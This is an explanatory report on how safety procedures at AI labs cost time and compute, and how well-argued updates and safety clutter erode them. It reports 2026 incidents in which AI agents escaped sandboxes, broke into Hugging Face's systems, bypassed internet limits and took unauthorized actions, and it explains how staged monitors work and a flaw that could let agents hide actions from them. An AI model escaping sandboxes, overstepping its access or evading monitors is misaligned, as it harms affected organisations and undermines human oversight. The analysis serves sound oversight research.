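# How safety procedures slow AI labs, and how they erode through updates that seem necessary

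## Safety procedures at AI labs and what it means to change them

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each uses safeguards, which are technical controls or procedures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system or theft of the system. Some safeguards are software that runs automatically, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Many are process constraints, which are rules about how staff work, such as a required approval, a required test or a ban on connecting an experiment to the internet. Process constraints usually protect against harm or theft by limiting how fast staff can work.

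Labs write most of their safety procedures before they know what the procedures will have to deal with. A procedure that suited last year's model may be pointless for this year's, or much too weak. So labs revise their procedures fairly often, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes to remove a protection that was slowing their work.

### The procedures a model meets

Protection begins with a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the measures it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, describes how an employee gets access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and asks a second person to authorise the request on the spot. The permission expires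 automatically after a limited period. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each change, and it makes particular teams responsible for the critical parts. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. This works because weights are large. For example, copying a one-terabyte model at ten megabytes a second (invented figures) would take more than a day, which gives the security team time to notice. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and not yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

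During training and testing, a model often runs programs and edits files. Labs let it do so inside a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The sandbox restricts what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. For some tasks, OpenAI also switches off internet access. But isolation is rarely total, because a model that writes software needs to install other people's software first. In mid-2026, OpenAI's sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

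Capability tests, which labs usually call evaluations, come next. Nick Joseph, head of training at Anthropic, described an early set in a May 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Testers checked whether Claude 3 could help with biological weapons by giving it multiple-choice questions, then running trials to see whether people did significantly better at relevant tasks with Claude than with a search engine. They checked whether the model could act on its own by setting it jobs such as planting a weakness in a popular open-source program or stealing a credential from a mock-up of Anthropic's service.

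The company deliberately makes these tests easier than the dangerous tasks it fears a model could do. Joseph described red lines, which are the dangerous capabilities, and yellow lines, which a model should cross well before it reaches them, leaving a safety buffer in between. A model that crosses a yellow line may still be harmless, but its developers have to stop and examine it. A model can fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the ability, which is the method's main weakness and was Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy.

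Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement of "early warning evaluations" and "alert thresholds". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff carry out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. They repeat it for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and they believe the difference could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

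Labs use test results when deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable if it has reached none of the thresholds. If it has reached one, the company must judge whether the risk that remains after protections is low enough. For misuse risks, it may consider what other companies' models already offer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of the board's members. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and the Trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway.

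The evidence at this point is often inconclusive. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A year earlier, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections without establishing that the model needed them.

Once customers are using a model, the lab relies on production safeguards, which are systems that monitor the model's use and block dangerous material. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material as it appears. Slower monitors review the traffic afterwards. They are more accurate because no user is waiting for them, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic also rewards outsiders for reporting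 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and retrains its classifiers on variations of those prompts. Labs do not necessarily apply production safeguards to their own experiments. When OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on unreleased models in July 2026, it did not use the same level of protection as in its public products.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These policies are conditional. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Google DeepMind lists the core components as identifying the capability levels that could pose severe risk, detecting when a model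 reaches them, preparing protections in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. Joseph liked the conditional form because people who expect danger soon and people who doubt that models will ever be dangerous can both agree to it.

The labs' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and some of the early promises were strong. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second document that applies parts of its framework to the Californian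 and European requirements.

Every company that has written such a policy seems to have expected to change it. METR, a research group that helped develop the idea of these policies, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve provided for updates, but only eight had conditions for halting development.

### Four ways to depart from a rule

At a hypothetical lab, the only rule is that nobody may open the model weights until a second person has approved the request. Late one night, an engineer needs the weights to fix a fault, but no approver is awake.

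The lab could respond by having its head of security rewrite the rule so that an automated check can replace the second person when the request is only to read the weights, not to copy them. This is an update, meaning a change to the written rule that applies from then on.

The duty manager could instead let this one engineer in alone for four hours, write down why, and leave the rule as it was for the next request. This is a waiver, which gives permission to depart from the rule in one case without changing the rule.

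The engineers on the night shift might instead use an unrecorded workaround. Without asking a manager, they agree to approve one another's requests from their phones as soon as the requests come in, without reading them. Every entry in the log still shows two names, which arguably satisfies the rule as written, but the second engineer no longer checks the request.

A plain violation is simpler. The engineer knows the rule, finds an old administrator account that needs no approval, and goes in through that.

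In practice, a manager who renews the same waiver every week has in effect updated the lab's rule without writing the update down. Exceptions also accumulate in well-run organisations. When Anthropic described its new security measures in 2025, it listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls among the work still to do.

Anthropic's current policy handles each kind of departure differently. For an update, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of what changed. The closest equivalent to a waiver is a temporary deviation from the protections the company has described. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy deviations in its next Risk Report, a public assessment issued every three to six months. Staff can report suspected violations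 anonymously. A workaround like the night shift's would be discovered only if someone involved reported it or if somebody asked why every approval took four seconds.

Updates need the closest attention of the four, even though they are the most open. After a violation, an auditor can still hold people to the original standard, but after an update the same conduct complies. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review doesn't assess outcomes. A reviewer checking only compliance could find a lab fully compliant after an update that had removed most of the protection. To see the loss, someone has to compare the new rule with its baseline, the version it replaced.

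### Why some updates are right

None of this makes updating suspect in itself. Joseph made the case for it in the 2024 interview, at a time when Anthropic's policy was less than a year old. (He pointed out that he worked under the policy and had not designed it.)

His clearest example was a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model passes an evaluation that was meant to signal danger, but the evaluation turns out to be easy in a way nobody foresaw. Keeping the rule would impose expensive precautions on a harmless model. He told 80,000 Hours that it would then be "very legitimate" to amend the policy and write a better test. The amendment would go to the board, and the new test would replace the old one.

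Joseph also thought that rules could be too precise. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had complained that words like "unlikely" and "substantial" left the company room to interpret the policy in its own favor. Joseph accepted the criticism and hoped to make the policy more concrete over time. But he said that a very specific rule can be damaging if it proves wrong, and that changing it reduces the company's credibility. Vague rules rarely need updating because people can bend them, so the advantage of a precise rule is that the company has to change it in public.

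In a third remark, however, he defended running a procedure that seemed unnecessary. Claude 3 was the first model that Anthropic put through the whole procedure, and part of him felt that doing so was "kind of silly" because he was already confident that the model was not catastrophically dangerous. But he saw it as practice. The company could safely make mistakes while the stakes were low, and it would need the process to run smoothly when they were high. So if a procedure feels pointless to a competent person at the time, that is weak evidence for dropping it. It may be there to prepare for a later model or to give practice to the people who will have to run it.

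Wiblin's deeper worry was that pressure would lead a company to weaken its policy. If the policy requires security that nobody yet knows how to achieve, and competitors carry on, the company can either wait, perhaps for years, or weaken the policy. He expected that even reluctant people would end up weakening it. Joseph answered that the company should pause and put its effort into safety and security. He could not picture colleagues agreeing to skip the policy for one model to make money. This is persuasive about such a crude request, which is close to asking for a violation, but less so about a well-argued update, because the policy allows for updates and conscientious staff would have no obvious reason to refuse one.

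### The question

Cutting a corner here means dropping protection to save time or money without good reason to think that the risk has fallen or that another safeguard covers it. Telling this apart from a needed correction at the time requires judging how good the reasons are, which is hard for people who would benefit from accepting them.

The difficulty is sharpest when a test gives an unwelcome result. Joseph said that if a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic would either put much heavier precautions in place or, if it concluded that the model was clearly still incapable of the real danger, go to the board about a better test. Google DeepMind has a similar provision. When a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from the dangerous level, their response may include moving the alert threshold. Both provisions are sensible, because a test or threshold that triggers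 too early should be changed, but labs tend to face that decision just after a model has triggered it, when a release is waiting.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test of whether labs' changes to their safety policies come from learning or from normalization. The title uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed. Barkett and colleagues concede that the policies' revision histories fit both this process and honest learning under difficult conditions. Over many revisions, however, changes that come from learning should follow new safety information, while changes that come from normalization should follow competitive events.

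That would help a historian more than a board member, who has only one proposal and one stated reason for it. The two sorts of event also overlap. Joseph was confident about Claude 3 partly because GPT-4, a competitor's model of nearly the same ability, had been on sale for a long time without causing a catastrophe.

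## What safety and security procedures cost in time and computing power

People who want to loosen a safety procedure usually argue that it is too great a burden, and they are often right about the burden. Staff have to build and run the safeguard, and it may use computing power ("compute") that could have trained a model or served customers. It makes researchers wait, and it prevents some experiments altogether because a researcher with a half-formed idea decides that getting permission would be too tedious. A lab can roughly measure the staff, compute and waiting time involved, but it has almost no record of the experiments that nobody proposed.

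Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training to improve security.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down after two events. In July, its models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains what the company had stopped.

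Immediately after the July incident, the company stopped jobs in its research clusters (the large groups of linked computers where it does experiments) that let frontier models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

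OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Staff used the two weeks to strengthen the research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend the monitoring. On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was doing smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

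The new security rules require stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model. They also put more barriers between risky jobs and the internet, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach it. Staff removed shared services that might have weaknesses and cut back permissions that people or programs held all the time. The strictest level applies to Astra and to all work related to hacking. Astra work that didn't meet this level had to stop, and in mid-August much of it was still waiting for engineers to move it to the new environments. The engineers moved safety and alignment research first (alignment means making AI systems behave as intended).

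OpenAI gave no total, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, though this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected to release new models soon. He said the pause would affect later models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

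A further pause in September was broader and shorter. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got around OpenAI's limits on internet access during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems again to look for others. It also decided never to resume training that model, so it lost at least some of the compute spent on the run.

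OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on about 20 September.

Anthropic's delays took longer to become public. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some work after incidents of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased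 models while staff built a classifier to monitor the training. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a newer version of the classifier. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic had paused particular environments rather than whole models, but anyone relying on the first would have underestimated how much the safeguards slowed its work.

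### Staff

In 2024 Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours that people and time were probably the main limits on Anthropic's progress, and that the company had plenty of compute and data by comparison. If so, a safeguard that occupies a good engineer delays other work as well as costing the lab a salary, because the lab cannot easily hire a replacement.

Two years later, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also gave security work to researchers from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes the company describing the effort as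 "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". If all 150 engineers stayed for six months, that would take 75 person-years from product work.

AI safety doesn't account for all of that. A company with many customers needs reliable systems and has to protect private data whether or not its models are dangerous. The move also began in April, more than three months before the incidents that led to Anthropic's training pause, so it was not simply a response to them.

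Safeguards take staff time to run as well as to build. Under OpenAI's new system, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone who understands the training run therefore has to be available at all hours, and a false alarm can waste computing time. If a false alarm stops a run on 10,000 chips for three hours, the lab loses 30,000 hours of chip time, unless it has other work ready for the chips.

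### Computing power

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces attempts at a task, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights according to the results. The 20% applies only to the inference, so monitoring should add a smaller percentage to the compute for a whole training run.

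Monitoring adds an even smaller percentage to the company's total compute. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, and that inference makes up 40% of a lab's compute, the total rises by 8%. If the monitored share is only 10%, the total rises by 2%. The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not disclosed its share. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

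The share has grown. OpenAI used to apply this kind of monitoring to the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier reinforcement learning and its own staff's use of frontier models. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools.

The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an automated investigator, which examines the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available, and may pass it on to a more powerful one. The total cost therefore depends heavily on how often the detectors raise a concern. As a rough formula,

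overhead = *d* + *f* × *r*

where *d* is the cost of the detectors, *f* is the fraction of activity that they pass on, and *r* is the cost of investigating a piece of activity compared with producing it. With invented figures, detectors that cost 5% and pass on 5% of activity to an investigator that costs three times as much as the original work give an overhead of 5% + 15%, or 20%. If the detectors pass on 10% instead, the overhead rises to 35%. This may be part of why OpenAI's costs vary substantially from one kind of work to another. A hacking exercise looks more like an attack than a mathematics exercise does, so it probably sets off more investigations.

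The estimate covers only monitoring. Stronger sandboxes, repeated attack tests and the extra alignment training that OpenAI now requires also use compute. A two-week pause in training mainly causes delay, since the lab can use its chips for other work in the meantime. The Deep View, a newsletter, reported Altman as saying that the slowdown had moved a significant amount of compute, and many researchers, to alignment research and monitoring.

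### Waiting

Delays multiply when several controls affect the same project. If each of five controls makes a project take 4% longer, together they make it take about 22% longer (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22). A team that used to finish fifty projects a year would finish about forty-one. With twenty such controls, a project would take more than twice as long (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.19). This assumes that each control slows down all the work, including the work that the other controls create. If two approvals can go ahead at the same time, the combined delay is smaller.

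A percentage is the wrong measure of the delay from some controls. Approval, for example, takes about as long for a short experiment as for a long one, so it slows short experiments proportionately more.

| Experiment | With a one-hour approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 hours | 10% |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 400% |

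By the same arithmetic, approvals become more of a nuisance as AI speeds up research. If a ten-hour experiment needs an hour's approval and AI tools cut the experiment to one hour, the researcher gets a result after two hours instead of eleven. The experiment runs ten times as fast, but the whole process is only five and a half times as fast. Even if the tools did the work instantly, the researcher would still wait an hour for approval. The part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

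Something like this seems to be happening in AI research, although approvals are only one possible cause. OpenAI has found that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that the agents succeed at increasingly complex tasks. But ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* quotes the company's warning that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures.

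Faster researchers also send in more requests, which lengthens the queue. Suppose requests arrive at random and a reviewer can handle an average of eight a day. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from request to decision, in working days, is 1 ÷ (capacity − demand). That is half a day with six requests a day and two days with seven and a half. A 25% increase in requests therefore makes the average wait four times as long, even with the same rule and the same reviewer.

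Waiting for approval delays researchers less when they have other work to do. A researcher with ten experiments under way can work on nine while the tenth awaits approval. In the 2024 interview, Joseph said that some research runs in parallel like this, but in other cases a researcher is building up an understanding of how something works and has to see one result before designing the next experiment. Researchers at Anthropic typically started with cheap versions of an experiment and worked up to expensive ones. A fixed wait therefore slows a project most in its early stage, when the experiments are shortest and each depends on the last.

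When a safeguard delays a model's release, the lab may lose waiting customers to competitors. But Joseph saw an advantage in making release depend on safeguards. If Anthropic cannot sell a model until it has suitable protections, the safety team is under the same pressure to deliver as the product teams, and the company has a commercial reason to help it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of the labs' efforts would depend partly on market pressure. A lab would fall less far behind if its competitors delayed their releases too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

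### Experiments that nobody tries

An engineer might have an idea that would take an hour to test and has a 5% chance of saving forty hours later. The expected saving is two hours (0.05 × 40), so the test is worth running. If a form and a discussion with the security team add an hour and a half, the test takes two and a half hours. That is more than the expected saving, so a sensible engineer would drop the idea.

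The lab's records will show no delay or refusal, because the engineer never sent a request. A manager who wanted to know how much research the approval process was preventing might look up the average waiting time, find that it was an hour and a half, and conclude that the effect was small. The manager would learn more by asking staff what they had given up on, or by comparing the number of short experiments before and after the rule came in. But people remember their abandoned ideas as better than they were, and a fall in small experiments could have other causes.

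Some of these lost experiments were dangerous or useless, and the lab is better off without them. But an approval process discourages ideas according to how much trouble they are to propose, which has little to do with how risky they are. A researcher may drop a harmless test of an odd idea, while a risky project with a large budget and a full-time manager is approved.

### Security that could stop a state

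The controls that the labs have described so far are mild compared with what they might need to stop a determined government from stealing their models. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for AI developers. The highest, SL5, is meant to defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

At Anthropic in 2025, an employee who wanted access to model weights needed a second person to authorise the request. Under security strong enough to withstand attacks by states, a randomly chosen second person might have to read all the code and every command whenever someone wanted to do anything unusual with the weights. The data centre and the office would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would need approval for many experiments and tools, and anyone whose workspace the security software locked by mistake would have to wait for a person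 to unlock it. Guards and locked doors are comparatively easy because they barely affect the research.

Keeping outside software off the network would also take a lot of work. AI researchers rely on many free packages, some of which one person maintains in their spare time. A lab could write its own replacements, but that would take engineers away from other work. The replacements might also contain more undiscovered weaknesses at first, because software with few users gets less testing. Some of the specialised hardware that RAND recommended did not exist at the time.

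Security procedures could hinder safety research more than other research, because much of it consists of examining the most capable model available, and every extra person with access adds a risk of a leak. Limits on outgoing data are a particular problem for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If a researcher records 8,000 two-byte numbers from each of a model's 80 layers for every token, a million tokens produce 1.28 terabytes of data. That is more than the weights of a one-terabyte model, and moving it at ten megabytes a second would take about a day and a half. A limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also hinder the researcher, unless they did all the analysis inside the secure network.

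People who know the work expect these measures to slow a lab down a lot, but they are judging from experience and have no measurements of the slowdown. Experts also disagree about how much security is needed. Some of those RAND consulted thought a middling level would be enough to stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. OpenAI's 20% is also an estimate, but it describes a system the company is running. It doesn't show how much longer a project would take in an office without the internet.

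Anthropic already blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, as Nolan reported. Its offices stay connected, so this should slow work much less than full isolation would.

### What safeguards save

Investigating security incidents also takes computing power. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and its AI systems had searched more than 7 billion log entries. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued the compute at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. Forlini considered about $7 million a safe estimate. These are outsiders' guesses, and OpenAI may not have spent extra money, because it could have used chips already budgeted for research. In that case, the investigation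 reduced the computing power available for research. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, said at the time that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The investigation's 3 million GPU hours would not by themselves justify the monitoring. At an overhead of 20%, they would be enough to monitor 15 million GPU hours of inference, which a lab running 100,000 chips on monitored work would use in just over six days. Unless such incidents happened about once a week, monitoring would take more chip time than investigating them afterwards.

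So the case for monitoring depends on the other consequences of an incident, which are harder to measure. They include part of OpenAI's delay last summer. After the July incident, the company had to review each job it had stopped, and engineers had to change some of them before they could restart. Building the same protections earlier would also have taken engineers and money, but the company could have chosen when to do it. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each organisation presumably had to work out what had happened on its own systems. Safeguards may also help a lab keep its staff. Freedman argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause.

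While training was stopped during the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in the company's own settings, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it restarted training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so they benefited from the fix too. OpenAI added that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet undetected by the monitors, which is some evidence that the monitoring was worth having.

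METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an external pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes when they reported in October. Monitoring uses as much compute whether or not agents can evade it, so the amount of compute used is a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

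A safeguard pays for itself if it costs less than the loss from an incident multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one. Suppose that monitoring costs $50 million a year and an incident would cost the lab $200 million. To break even, the monitoring has to cut the yearly chance of an incident by 25 percentage points, which would be hard for any safeguard to do. But if the same incident would do $10 billion of damage to everyone affected, a cut of half a percentage point would justify the cost. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities well.) A lab that counts only its own losses will therefore reject some safeguards that the public would want it to have.

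Victims can narrow that gap by making the lab compensate them. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute and complete records of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported at the time that OpenAI had not agreed to either request.

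## Why procedures pile up and how to make them cheaper

OpenAI added most of its 2026 controls within weeks of an incident, when the need for them was obvious. Some will probably become unnecessary as models and tools change. Older industries have had this problem for decades, and safety researchers who study them find that organisations add rules easily and seldom remove them.

### Safety clutter

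Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker (2018) described "safety clutter" as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways it forms. Duplication means several activities do the same job, as when two teams at a lab ask an engineer for the same information on different forms. Generalisation applies a rule where the risk is absent, as when office staff have to follow a procedure meant for people who handle model weights. Over-specification turns a simple check into a long one.

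Raheemy and colleagues looked for clutter in construction. They held three day-long discussions with 29 safety specialists, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews at 11 sites. They concluded that clutter usually comes from how people carry out an activity, and that the activity itself may be worth keeping. For example, a briefing before a job is useful, but one supervisor described a crew that heard the same heat warning for the same task in three meetings in one day. The remedy is to drop two of the three warnings.

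Redesign can't fix a practice that rests on a mistake or no longer fits the work. In AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a safety coordinator describes a policy that is "still there" although it "does not match what we actually do now".

### Why adding is easier than removing

Suppose an AI agent at a lab deletes a colleague's dataset during an experiment. Within a week, the security team requires a manager's approval before any agent deletes a file. The rule is quick to write, and it shows that the lab has responded. It also covers agents clearing out their own temporary files, because nobody had time to work out which deletions matter. Raheemy and colleagues heard of the same thing on building sites, where a serious accident often led to a blanket requirement that also covered people who didn't face the risk. One field leader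 complained that nobody stopped to ask why the existing procedures had failed.

The security team doesn't need to prove that its rule will work. In *how organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, myosh quotes a Griffith University researcher who found that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity.

The rule then takes time from other teams, and that time doesn't appear in the security team's budget. If 300 researchers each lose five minutes a day, the lab loses 25 hours a day, about the working time of three people.

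A year later, the lab has automatic backups and can undo any deletion in minutes, so the approval no longer protects much. A researcher who got the rule removed would save the lab about 6,000 hours a year but personally gain only 20. If an agent then deleted something the backups missed, people would remember who asked for the change. Nobody is likely to blame the manager who leaves the rule alone. Each person therefore has good reason to put up with a rule that the lab as a whole would be better without.

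Also, no one is responsible for judging whether a project can handle all of its rules together, though each rule may have an owner who can defend it. On the building sites, Raheemy and colleagues found few regular occasions for deciding what to stop doing.

People tend to overlook removal even when blame isn't involved. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) report eight experiments on how people improve things. In one, which they described to UVA Today for *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, participants could earn a dollar by making a Lego platform strong enough to hold a real brick, but each extra piece cost ten cents. The best solution was to remove the existing support and let the platform rest on the base, but about 60% added pieces instead. More people found the better solution when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces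 was free, although both groups already knew this. People also added more when they were distracted, as staff at a lab may be when they write rules in the week after an incident.

At AI labs, outsiders may also object when a procedure is removed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, complains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people treated the old version as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change. The critics have reason to be suspicious, since a lab that was cutting corners would also say the protection it removed was unnecessary.

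Most of the evidence on clutter comes from construction, and it's not clear how much clutter AI labs have. They are young companies, and some of their staff have complained of too few controls. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised concerns about weak controls since before ChatGPT. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. But a lab can have both problems at once, for example if it requires three approvals for a harmless experiment and none for reading a secret design.

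### When people stop reading the prompts

Clutter can also make a lab less safe, because people have a limited amount of attention and a useless check uses some of it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A few months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting a task, so they were evidently willing to refuse when a question seemed worth thinking about.

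A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

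The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because they let most of the dangerous commands through even when fresh. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their ordinary work, or they may have cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

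Some users avoid the prompts altogether because they interrupt too often, so the prompts no longer work as a control for them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. About half of the people who use the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything.

Hospitals have studied the same problem for longer, under the name "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software showed them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit.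 Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

Suppose that a clinician who sees one reminder per visit accepts 40% of them (an invented starting point), and that the acceptance rate keeps falling by 30% with each extra reminder.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
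| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

From the fourth reminder on, each additional reminder reduces the total number that the clinician acts on. This is only an illustration, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders and did not change the number themselves. Something else about the clinicians or their patients may explain part of the difference.

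They also tested whether clinicians tire of a reminder and respond to it less over the months, and found no such decline for six new reminders. Seeing more patients didn't make clinicians less responsive either. Cutting repeated reminders and sending fewer at once therefore look more promising than redesigning old ones to seem new.

Alarms on patient monitors have caused similar trouble. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off.

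### Ways to make a control cheaper

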